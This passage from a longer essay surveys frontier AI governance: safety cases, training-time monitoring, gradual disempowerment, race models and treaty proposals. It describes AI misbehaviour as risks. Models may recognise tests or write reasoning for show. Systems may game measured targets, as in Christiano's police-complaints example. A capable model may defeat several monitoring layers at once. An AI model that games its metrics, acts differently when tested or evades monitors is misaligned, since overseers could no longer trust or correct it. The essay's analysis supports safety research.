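OpenAI's broader answer is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. Unlike a list of passed tests, a safety case has to explain why the results justify the conclusion.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". Requiring it during training is better than checking only before release, because dangerous behaviour can begin in training. OpenAI has also paused a significant number of its research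 workloads until they meet stricter security requirements.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track evaluation awareness, meaning whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write it for show. OpenAI also wants live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of the finished model.

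By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a safety review before each stage of development. It also admitted that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it surrounds models with monitoring and containment. Several layers are better than one. If three layers each fail 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together once in 1,000 times if their failures are independent, but could do so up to one time in ten if the same ability lets a model defeat them all. A safety case for a very capable model would have to show that its layers don't share a weakness. thezvi thinks that even OpenAI's full list wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though he calls it far better than current practice.

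Amodei relies more on outside testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that qualified third parties test the most capable models for four risks, including loss of control, and that the government be able to block or reverse a release. He compares this to aircraft certification. Independent testers have less reason than the developer to want a model to pass, but Amodei himself warned in January that a model might recognise when it is being tested, which an aircraft can't do. His proposal would be stronger if it required evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour.

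### Whether the leaders accept that there may be one try

None of the three men says in these statements that developers may get only one try. OpenAI did acknowledge the possibility in its February 2023 post on planning for AGI, which Soares had criticised in draft. It wanted to release weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will get only one try however many systems they release beforehand, while OpenAI treated this as a problem that good planning could mostly avoid.

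Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that threatens humanity, and that stricter rules might then be necessary. For now, he says, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves", and he wants governments to prepare to respond faster as new dangers appear. This approach makes sense for dangers that appear gradually, but it offers no protection against one that first appears when it is too late to respond.

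Pachocki is more worried about timing. He wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Under the capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman propose, the first proof of adequate safeguards would concern monitorability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This would give people more chances to catch a problem before the last step. But the proof would still have to come from systems below the threshold, and OpenAI hasn't explained what evidence from those systems would be enough to justify building one that people might be unable to switch off.

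## Handing decisions over to AI

Step five of the argument concerns AI systems that pass every safety test honestly and obey every order, but could still leave people without control. People let a machine make one decision because it decides better or more cheaply than they do, then let it make another, and eventually find that they can't take the decisions back. Samuel Butler joked about something similar in 1863, but serious accounts of how it might happen are recent.

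### Christiano on measurable goals

Paul Christiano was working on alignment at OpenAI when he published *What failure looks like* in March 2019. Half of the essay is about systems that learn to seek influence, which belongs with step three. The other half describes humanity going out "with a whimper", without any machine rebelling.

Christiano points out that training by trial and error works best when results are quick and easy to measure. Police can count reported crimes more easily than actual ones, and a company can count clicks more easily than it can tell whether it has improved anyone's life. People have long faced such gaps and mostly handle them by using judgment. For example, a mayor will ask questions if the crime figures fall while her neighbours are still being burgled. Christiano expected AI to make the pursuit of measurable targets much more powerful without improving that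 kind of judgment as much.

Suppose the police train a system to reduce complaints. At first it prevents crime. When the easy gains run out, it learns that complaints also fall if the form is longer, if failures stay out of the news, or if citizens believe they are safe. Someone notices and adds an anonymous survey to the target, and the system learns how to change the survey results. People can keep fixing the measure for a while, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for them, so they give that job to AI as well and train it on another measure.

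Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. In one of his examples, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. But their advisers have become so persuasive that the investors only think they are changing it.

The systems in this story never disobey, but they aren't aligned, because they pursue what somebody measured instead of what anybody intended. A reader could fairly object that better alignment would solve the problem, and the next account was written to withstand that objection.

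### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, buying, suing and regulating. Institutions also need people in order to function, which gives people influence even where they have no formal say. AI could remove that need, and the paper predicts that deliberate steering would then weaken.

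Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make things people want because they need customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people spend 100 units a year and AI-run companies buy nothing from one another. Some years later, people still spend 100, but the companies buy 900 from one another, mostly chips, electricity and land. Nobody's income has fallen, but people now account for only a tenth of spending and have to bid against the companies for electricity and land. Shareholders would still have a claim on the profits, but most people own few shares, and ownership is only worth something while a state enforces it.

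None of this requires a single, highly intelligent machine. Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that physicists don't run the world. He argues that power comes largely from authority and trust, which get many people to work together, so he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". One reader replied that this isn't reassuring, because AI systems can copy themselves and share what they know, which already makes them good at working together.

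In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, gives the clearest version of the argument as it applies to the state. He writes that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials willing to carry out orders, and taxpayers willing to fund them. A government with autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres would need much less cooperation. Ball's title comes from James Madison, who doubted that written rules alone could restrain people seeking power. On this view, a constitution lasts partly because those in power need the people it protects.

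Governments funded by oil are the closest thing to a test of this claim. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. One explanation is that rulers who don't need taxes have less reason to bargain with taxpayers. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo looked at countries over a longer period and found no such effect. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and stayed one. The evidence is mixed, and it covers only part of the claim, because even the richest oil state still needs soldiers and clerks.

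The argument about culture is the most speculative. Ideas have so far needed human minds to spread, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them. AI systems can now write and recommend content and reply to one another, and some people already treat them as friends. Ideas could spread because AI systems pass them on, or because they keep people attached to those systems, whether or not they benefit people.

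Normally one institution can correct another. Voters who dislike what a company does can elect a government that regulates it. But the company's money influences the government, and both influence what voters read. Kulveit and his co-authors think all three could drift away from human interests together, perhaps permanently. They think this might even end in extinction if machines outbid people for what they need to live. They don't estimate how likely this is.

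### A benefits office, step by step

Each step in handing decisions over to AI can be sensible. In an invented example, a disability benefits office has 5,000 officers who each decide four claims a day, for a total of 20,000.

1. The office gets an AI system that drafts decisions, and officers sign them. Claimants wait days instead of months.
2. An audit looks at the cases where an officer overruled the draft. A panel of experts sides with the AI three times out of four. Keeping officers in charge of simple claims now means knowingly making more mistakes, so the ministry lets the system decide those alone.
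3. The ministry cuts the staff to 500, who handle the hard cases. New recruits used to learn on simple claims and no longer can.
4. Claimants get AI too. Claims and appeals cost nothing to write, and the number rises to 100,000 a day. The 500 officers can read 2,000 of them, or 2 per cent, and the system picks which.
5. The rules need updating, and only the system has seen all the cases. It drafts new ones that are fairer by every measure anyone can think of and run to 40,000 pages. Legislators vote on a summary, which an AI system also wrote.
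6. A new government wins an election on a promise to put people back in charge. It can order the system to stop, and the system will obey at once. The next morning, 98 per cent of claims have nobody to decide them, so the government leaves it running.

The system is aligned throughout, in the sense that it does what the ministry intends. But people can no longer correct it, because they don't understand the rules well enough to know what is wrong, and they can't replace it, because they no longer have the staff. The ministry could easily have gone back at the first step. It could have kept that option by having trained officers decide a random tenth of claims without the system's help, but it would have had to pay them every year and would have seen no benefit until it needed them.

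The 5,000 people who used to work in the office could also refuse an order. A minister who wanted to cut off payments to a city that had voted against him would have needed most of them to cooperate, and some would have leaked the order or gone on strike. The obedient AI system can cut off the payments overnight. Handing decisions over to AI may therefore first give more power to whoever commands the machines, and only later leave everyone with less power.

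### Whether aligned systems would prevent this

One objection is that a truly aligned system would warn people. Someone at the ministry could ask at step three whether the office was about to lose something it couldn't get back, and the system would say yes. Everyone might also have an aligned AI representative that reads the 40,000 pages, objects to the bad ones and bargains on their behalf.

Kulveit and his co-authors reply that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, because competition puts pressure on the people and organisations giving the orders. Suppose two rival companies each earn 100 with people in charge. If one hands its decisions to AI and the other doesn't, the first earns 130 and the second 60. If both do, each earns 80. An honest adviser would tell either owner to automate, because the company would earn 130 rather than 100 if its rival didn't automate,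 and 80 rather than 60 if it did. The adviser would also correctly warn that both companies would earn more if neither automated than if both did, but neither owner could secure that outcome alone.

AI representatives raise a different problem, which is that a client can't check the work of a representative that understands her interests better than she does, even though that understanding is what makes it useful. Christiano's investors couldn't check their advisers' work either, but those advisers were misaligned, while her representative might be excellent. If it is, she may be well looked after, but she will no longer be deciding much.

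The objection still weakens the argument. The two owners need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep, and aligned systems might be very good at drafting one and detecting cheating. Whether that would be enough depends mostly on when people make the agreement. They can enforce it by striking or refusing to pay if they make it while companies and governments still need them, but they may have nothing to bargain with if they wait.

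### Perfectly aligned and still beyond control

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that too great a gap in understanding may put AI beyond control "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI". This warning goes further than any earlier statement on the subject by the head of a leading AI company. Most warnings about superintelligence, including Good's, concern misaligned AI, and in June 2025 Altman still treated solving alignment as the main condition. By November 2026 he wanted a limit that would remain after alignment had been solved.

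The claim looks like a contradiction, because a perfectly aligned system would stop when told to. Altman and Brockman don't explain it, but one plausible reading is that people could overrule the system but wouldn't know when they should. A beginner at chess would be in this position if a grandmaster suggested every move. The beginner can refuse any suggestion but doesn't know which ones to refuse. If he accepts them all, the grandmaster is playing the game, and if he refuses some at random, he loses. Patients trust doctors in a similar way, but they can ask a second doctor. With a system vastly beyond human understanding, only another AI could give a second opinion.

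Norbert Wiener also worried that machines would be too fast for people to follow. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that in five to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Altman told the UN Security Council in September that AI systems could come to make decisions that people no longer understand or control.

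The first of the essay's two principles is that the limit on how smart superintelligence becomes should be set relative to people and rise as safety methods improve "and as human capabilities grow". The last condition is ambiguous. If it refers to people's own abilities, the limit will rise very slowly, unless something like brain implants speeds this up. If it includes what people can do with AI tools, every better tool raises the limit on the next one, so the limit restrains very little.

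The second principle is that developers should have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each capability threshold. This is more familiar, and it would be just as useful against a misaligned system.

Neither principle helps much in the case of the benefits office, where it was enough that the AI was cheap and somewhat better than the officers at deciding claims. The same is true of the company in *The Silent Consensus*, Ball's lecture on why owners might give up control. A limit set anywhere above human ability would allow both cases. Altman and Brockman's limit would help with machines that people can't understand, but people can also hand decisions to machines they understand fairly well, because everyone else is doing so. Their essay presents commercial competition mainly as a good thing that drives progress, gives people choice and prevents a concentration of power.

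They end with a commitment that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and they think every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. This is a stronger statement of priorities than anything OpenAI had published before, since "never" rules out using competition as a justification. But the promise is hard to apply, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a given way of building superintelligence surrendered control, and in a gradual handover no single model would cause that loss. Someone at the benefits office could have made the same commitment on the first day and believed at every step that they were keeping it.

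Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if they didn't. The Spanish-language site Diario TI adds that the essay gives governments no specific role. OpenAI was more specific in 2023, when it suggested an international inspectorate. According to NDTV Profit, Altman called the new proposal "a high-level idea" in a post accompanying the essay and said that the details would matter a lot. That is reasonable for a first proposal, but other companies have nothing definite to agree to until those details exist.

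### Perplexity as a limit

Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds on perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

To measure perplexity, a developer shows a model a text piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n\right)^{-1/n}$$

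Suppose the text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

The measure has several advantages. It changes smoothly as models improve, it doesn't run out of hard questions as benchmarks do, and nobody has to judge the answers. A developer can also use it before spending months on the later stages of training. It is a good guide to progress in the first stage of training when one company compares its own models on the same private text.

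Comparing companies is much harder because models read text in pieces of words, and each company divides text up differently. Suppose two models give a 1,000-word article the same overall probability, 1 in 2^3000. If the first divides the article into 1,000 pieces, its perplexity is 2^3, or 8. If the second divides it into 1,500 pieces, its perplexity is 2^2, or 4. The second model looks twice as good, even though both predicted the article equally well. Companies could fix this by measuring per character instead of per piece.

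They would still have to agree on the text. Legal contracts are easier to predict than poems, and a model trained on the test text will score very well on it without being any smarter. A secret text held by an independent party would solve both problems, but the essay doesn't propose one. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, Diario TI reports.

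Pachocki also conceded that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also doesn't capture how long a model can work alone, what tools it has or how many copies are running, and these matter at least as much to whether people hand decisions over. If regulators set a limit on perplexity alone, a company could stop just short of it and put all its computing power into later training instead. The proposal therefore depends heavily on using the measure "alongside other evaluations".

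Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues found that people were worse than GPT-3 Ada, a small and now obsolete model, at predicting the next piece of ordinary internet text. By this measure AI passed human ability years ago, when it could barely hold a conversation. So perplexity can rank models, but it can't show how far one exceeds people in the sense Altman and Brockman care about. Someone would have to use other evidence to decide which score corresponds to "too far beyond us".

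### The handover dispute

The essay came at the end of a month-long argument about whether anyone in the industry wants to hand decisions over to AI. Altman had been arguing for human control since at least August, when he told the podcaster David Senra that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future". TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports that people took him to be referring to Amodei.

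The Tribune reported that in early November Altman rejected a future in which people do the tasks that AI systems consider worth rewarding. At *The New York Times'* DealBook Summit, with Brockman beside him, he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". According to Business Today, he said that preventing one requires accounting for competitive pressure and for both accidental and intentional transfers of control. He also said that if curing cancer means that "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future", this is "a terrible sales pitch". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes that remark and one by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

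Three days later, Axios reported who they seemed to have in mind. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning, which resembles the case for self-driving cars, is that refusing to let AI decide becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably prevent deaths better than any person. Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, disclosed in a court case, that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

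Mills collected several of Amodei's remarks. In February, Amodei said people will "really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order people around. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions than AI.

Amodei's most awkward remark is in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Near the end, he asks how people will live once AI is so cheap and effective that their work no longer earns them a living. He mentions one possibility, an economy of AI systems that gives people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", with that judgment ultimately derived from human values. Altman's early November post describes the same arrangement in almost the same words, so he was probably answering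 this passage, although he didn't name Amodei.

The passage is less alarming in context than Altman made it sound. Amodei offers the idea as one of several, alongside a universal basic income, and says they all have many possible problems. But the passage does describe the dependence that Kulveit and his co-authors fear. Machines whose values came from people would decide what each person gets, and Amodei doesn't say there how people could overrule them.

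Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often publicly argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. He wrote that it was "absurd to suggest" he wanted people to surrender their free will. Advocates of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, he said, and even if they were right, he would not trade "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

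Amodei then distinguished letting AI run the world from letting it do tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. His view of handing over such tasks is "mixed". He thinks it would save many lives, but he would limit how independently AI builds its successors and might slow or stop some uses to give workers time to adapt. He accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", by which he meant repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans.

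Elon Musk reposted Amodei's statement with the single word "Interesting". He has said for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". Butler similarly expected machines to keep people as people keep dogs, and neither man was recommending this outcome. Musk proposes connecting brains to computers so that people can keep up.

Axios stood by its report, and Amodei's reply doesn't really contradict it, since Mills described what some employees believe and Amodei described his own beliefs. The headline's phrase "Anthropic vision" goes further than her sources do. Amodei answered the criticism of his views on autonomous weapons by pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its current models for them. He didn't mention the passage about rewards or explain what he had meant by turning over life-critical decisions.

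His distinction between governing and doing tasks is sound for a single task. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. The distinction is less helpful when many tasks are automated at once, because governing consists largely of tasks such as deciding claims, drafting rules and summarising them for legislators. The benefits office automated only tasks, and nobody there proposed government by AI. Altman has the same problem, since OpenAI sells the same kind of automation and customers who used it sensibly would produce a "gradual handover". Castro is probably right that the two men disagree less than their language suggests.

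If Amodei or Altman listed the decisions that people should keep even when AI would make them better, it would be clearer where the two agree. Such a list needs a reason for keeping those decisions, and the reasons offered so far differ. Amodei cites legitimacy, and Altman cites agency. Ball argues from history that civilisation should remain people's because they built it, a view he calls "human chauvinism". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that he gives people little reason to stay in charge beyond not losing control. The objection is fair, and it matters in practice because a benefits office handing decisions to AI could point, at every step, to claimants who got their money sooner.

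## Competition between developers and the proposed remedies

A developer may think that superintelligence could end in disaster and build it anyway, because it expects somebody else to. Hinton called this reasoning the "normal excuse", and it is step six of the argument. Developers who reason this way can end up like the two rival owners who each hand their company to AI, although both would earn more if neither did. Two mathematical models help to show when the excuse is good.

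### Why teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

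A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind which of them builds it, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two developers with e = 1. Their capabilities are random between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.54. The other has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. They stop there because a developer that cut further, to 0.4, would lower its own expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.24. The race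 has halved both developers' expected payoffs and raised the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent, although neither has misjudged the risk.

With less enmity, this race would not start. If each developer values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.5, both expect 0.75 under complete safety. A developer that cut its safety to 0.9 would expect slightly less, 0.595 × 0.9 + 0.405 × 0.5 = 0.74.

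The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this model because a team's own safety cuts hurt it only if it wins, and with five teams any one team usually loses. However, extra teams can lower the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut safety.

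In every row, the risk is higher when teams know more. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader lowers its safety level just enough to make the runner-up give up. At e = 1 its safety level equals its lead, so a leader ahead by 0.5 accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and one ahead by 0.1 accepts 90 per cent. Amodei says American labs are usually only a few months apart, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and a close race is the dangerous case in this model.

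This result is a problem for anyone who wants labs to be more open about their progress. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Openness is therefore risky if rivals use it only to see how close the race is, but useful if it lets them check that everyone is keeping an agreement.

### When everyone shares the catastrophe

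Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very bad catastrophe wouldn't frighten everyone out of racing.

In an example with invented numbers, the first developer to deploy gains 100 if its system is safe, which has a probability of 80 per cent, and loses 10 either way. If the system is unsafe, the resulting catastrophe makes each developer lose 1,000. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130. Letting a rival deploy an equally risky system is worth −0.2 × 1,000 = −200, so going first is better by 70. If the catastrophe makes each developer lose 10,000, the figures are −1,930 and −2,000, and going first is still better by 70. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whoever deploys, so it cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers deploy despite expecting a loss. This region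 grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

A developer who thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If the rival's system has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, letting it go first is worth −300, so the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium". With a catastrophe of 10,000 the premium is 1,000, so among developers who trust themselves more than their rivals, those who expect the worst catastrophe should race hardest.

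Tan gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before someone builds an unsafe one. He says the "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and getting others to copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. This mechanism is plausible and differs from Tan's. But Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build AI first has the same form as the saviour premium.

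Tan's cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy whatever happens. If both developers wait, each gets 0, which is much better than −130. With equally risky systems and a catastrophe of 1,000, going first is better only if the chance that the rival will deploy is above 65 per cent. With a catastrophe of 10,000, that threshold rises to 96.5 per cent. So a worse catastrophe does deter developers who are unsure whether their rivals will deploy.

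Racing therefore stops being rational when a developer has good reason to think that others will match its restraint. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found in a 2025 paper that mutual restraint can be stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of being first. He says they describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because companies can still revise their beliefs about each other during a race, and an agreement with inspections would give them reason to do so.

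Changing the payoffs can also make racing irrational. In the first example, guaranteeing the loser 44 per cent of the prize would remove the advantage of going first. A penalty of 350 for deploying an unsafe system would do the same, since a developer with a 20 per cent chance of failure would face an expected penalty of 70. Tan wants developers to deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without independent certification, because nobody could collect a penalty after an extinction. He expects inspections to reduce the pressure to race only while both sides are far from winning, because once one side gets close, the other may rush to deploy an unsafe system rather than lose.

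He also predicts that small disasters won't slow the race. The attack on Hugging Face partly tests this prediction and is some evidence against it, because Amodei gave the attack as one of two reasons for asking the industry to slow down. However, asking for a slowdown is much easier than slowing down.

### What those who warn have asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab did. The signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

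In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a six-month pause in 2023 made little sense. He doubts anyone could have used the extra time well, since the models of that year were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment on them to learning human psychology from bacteria. This criticism is fair if a pause is useful only for research inside the labs. But governments could have spent the six months working out how to inspect training runs, which most later proposals depend on.

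The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed. The short statement doesn't specify which training runs would break the ban or how anyone would detect them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tried to answer those questions. They work at MIRI, and they drafted a full treaty. It would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a run uses:

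- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans training.

The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so developers could not train new models on that scale, though people could go on using existing ones. Anthropic's own proposal for regulation, from June 2026, starts at ten times the treaty's limit. It covers only developers who train above 10^25 FLOP and have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports.

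The treaty relies on controlling chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which few companies make. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers, then track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hundred such sets linked over the internet could in theory do it in 18 days, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden networks.

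Controlling chips isn't enough, because better methods get more capability out of the same computing power. The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Such research is much harder to police than a data centre, since a researcher can have a good idea anywhere. The treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Members would put pressure on countries outside it, first with measures such as sanctions, and would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

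Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose useful AI, perhaps for decades, and the United States would lose its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and the controls could help an authoritarian government. They also say that the political will doesn't exist yet. They still think the proposal is better than accepting even a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

### What leaders and staff have asked for

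Employees of frontier labs asked for less. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories pointed out that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this will speed up progress. They want the industry to be able to slow down. So many may have signed because people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree that the industry should be able to.

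In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he proposed a three-step plan. He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment.

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check training as well as finished models and report incidents.
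2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes this commitment from the plan's other two steps, which would also bind competitors. The commitment is credible because a company that lets outsiders in has to spend money and give up secrecy. Musk's whole reply to the essay was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Altman endorsed the full plan.

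Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The objection is right about evaluators who come in by invitation, because they can tell the public about a problem but can't make the company fix it. They can also disclose only what they see, and thezvi reports that the labs promised evaluators full access but haven't given it, partly to protect trade secrets.

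Rival companies that agree to improve their products more slowly could look like a cartel under competition law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for such agreements. He also describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a speed limit on AI self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War SALT treaties. The article objects that SALT limited missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

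Altman and Amodei spoke about the subject at the UN Security Council on 23 September, where Altman warned about decisions that people no longer understand. The United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions, so any binding limit set by the Council would need both governments' agreement, as would the last step Amodei proposes.

Six days later, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

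Amodei set out a stronger version in Part 2, on 30 November. He had concluded that self-regulation was not enough, because one company that broke the rules could endanger the public. He proposed five principles for a law covering only frontier companies:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
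- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed third parties run much the same tests that he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and regulators can block a training run or internal use as well as a release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to accept them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** This is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** Regulators can stop a company from training or deploying a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

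The rules on training and internal use are the most valuable part, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Capability thresholds avoid penalising an inefficient model, but they require good tests. He doesn't say where the thresholds should be, and would let a qualified agency set them. His proposal resembles the one Altman and Brockman made the same day, except that they gave governments no specific role.

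Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Such liability raises the private cost of deploying first, as Tan recommends. But a court can award damages only after the harm, so liability does little to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts.

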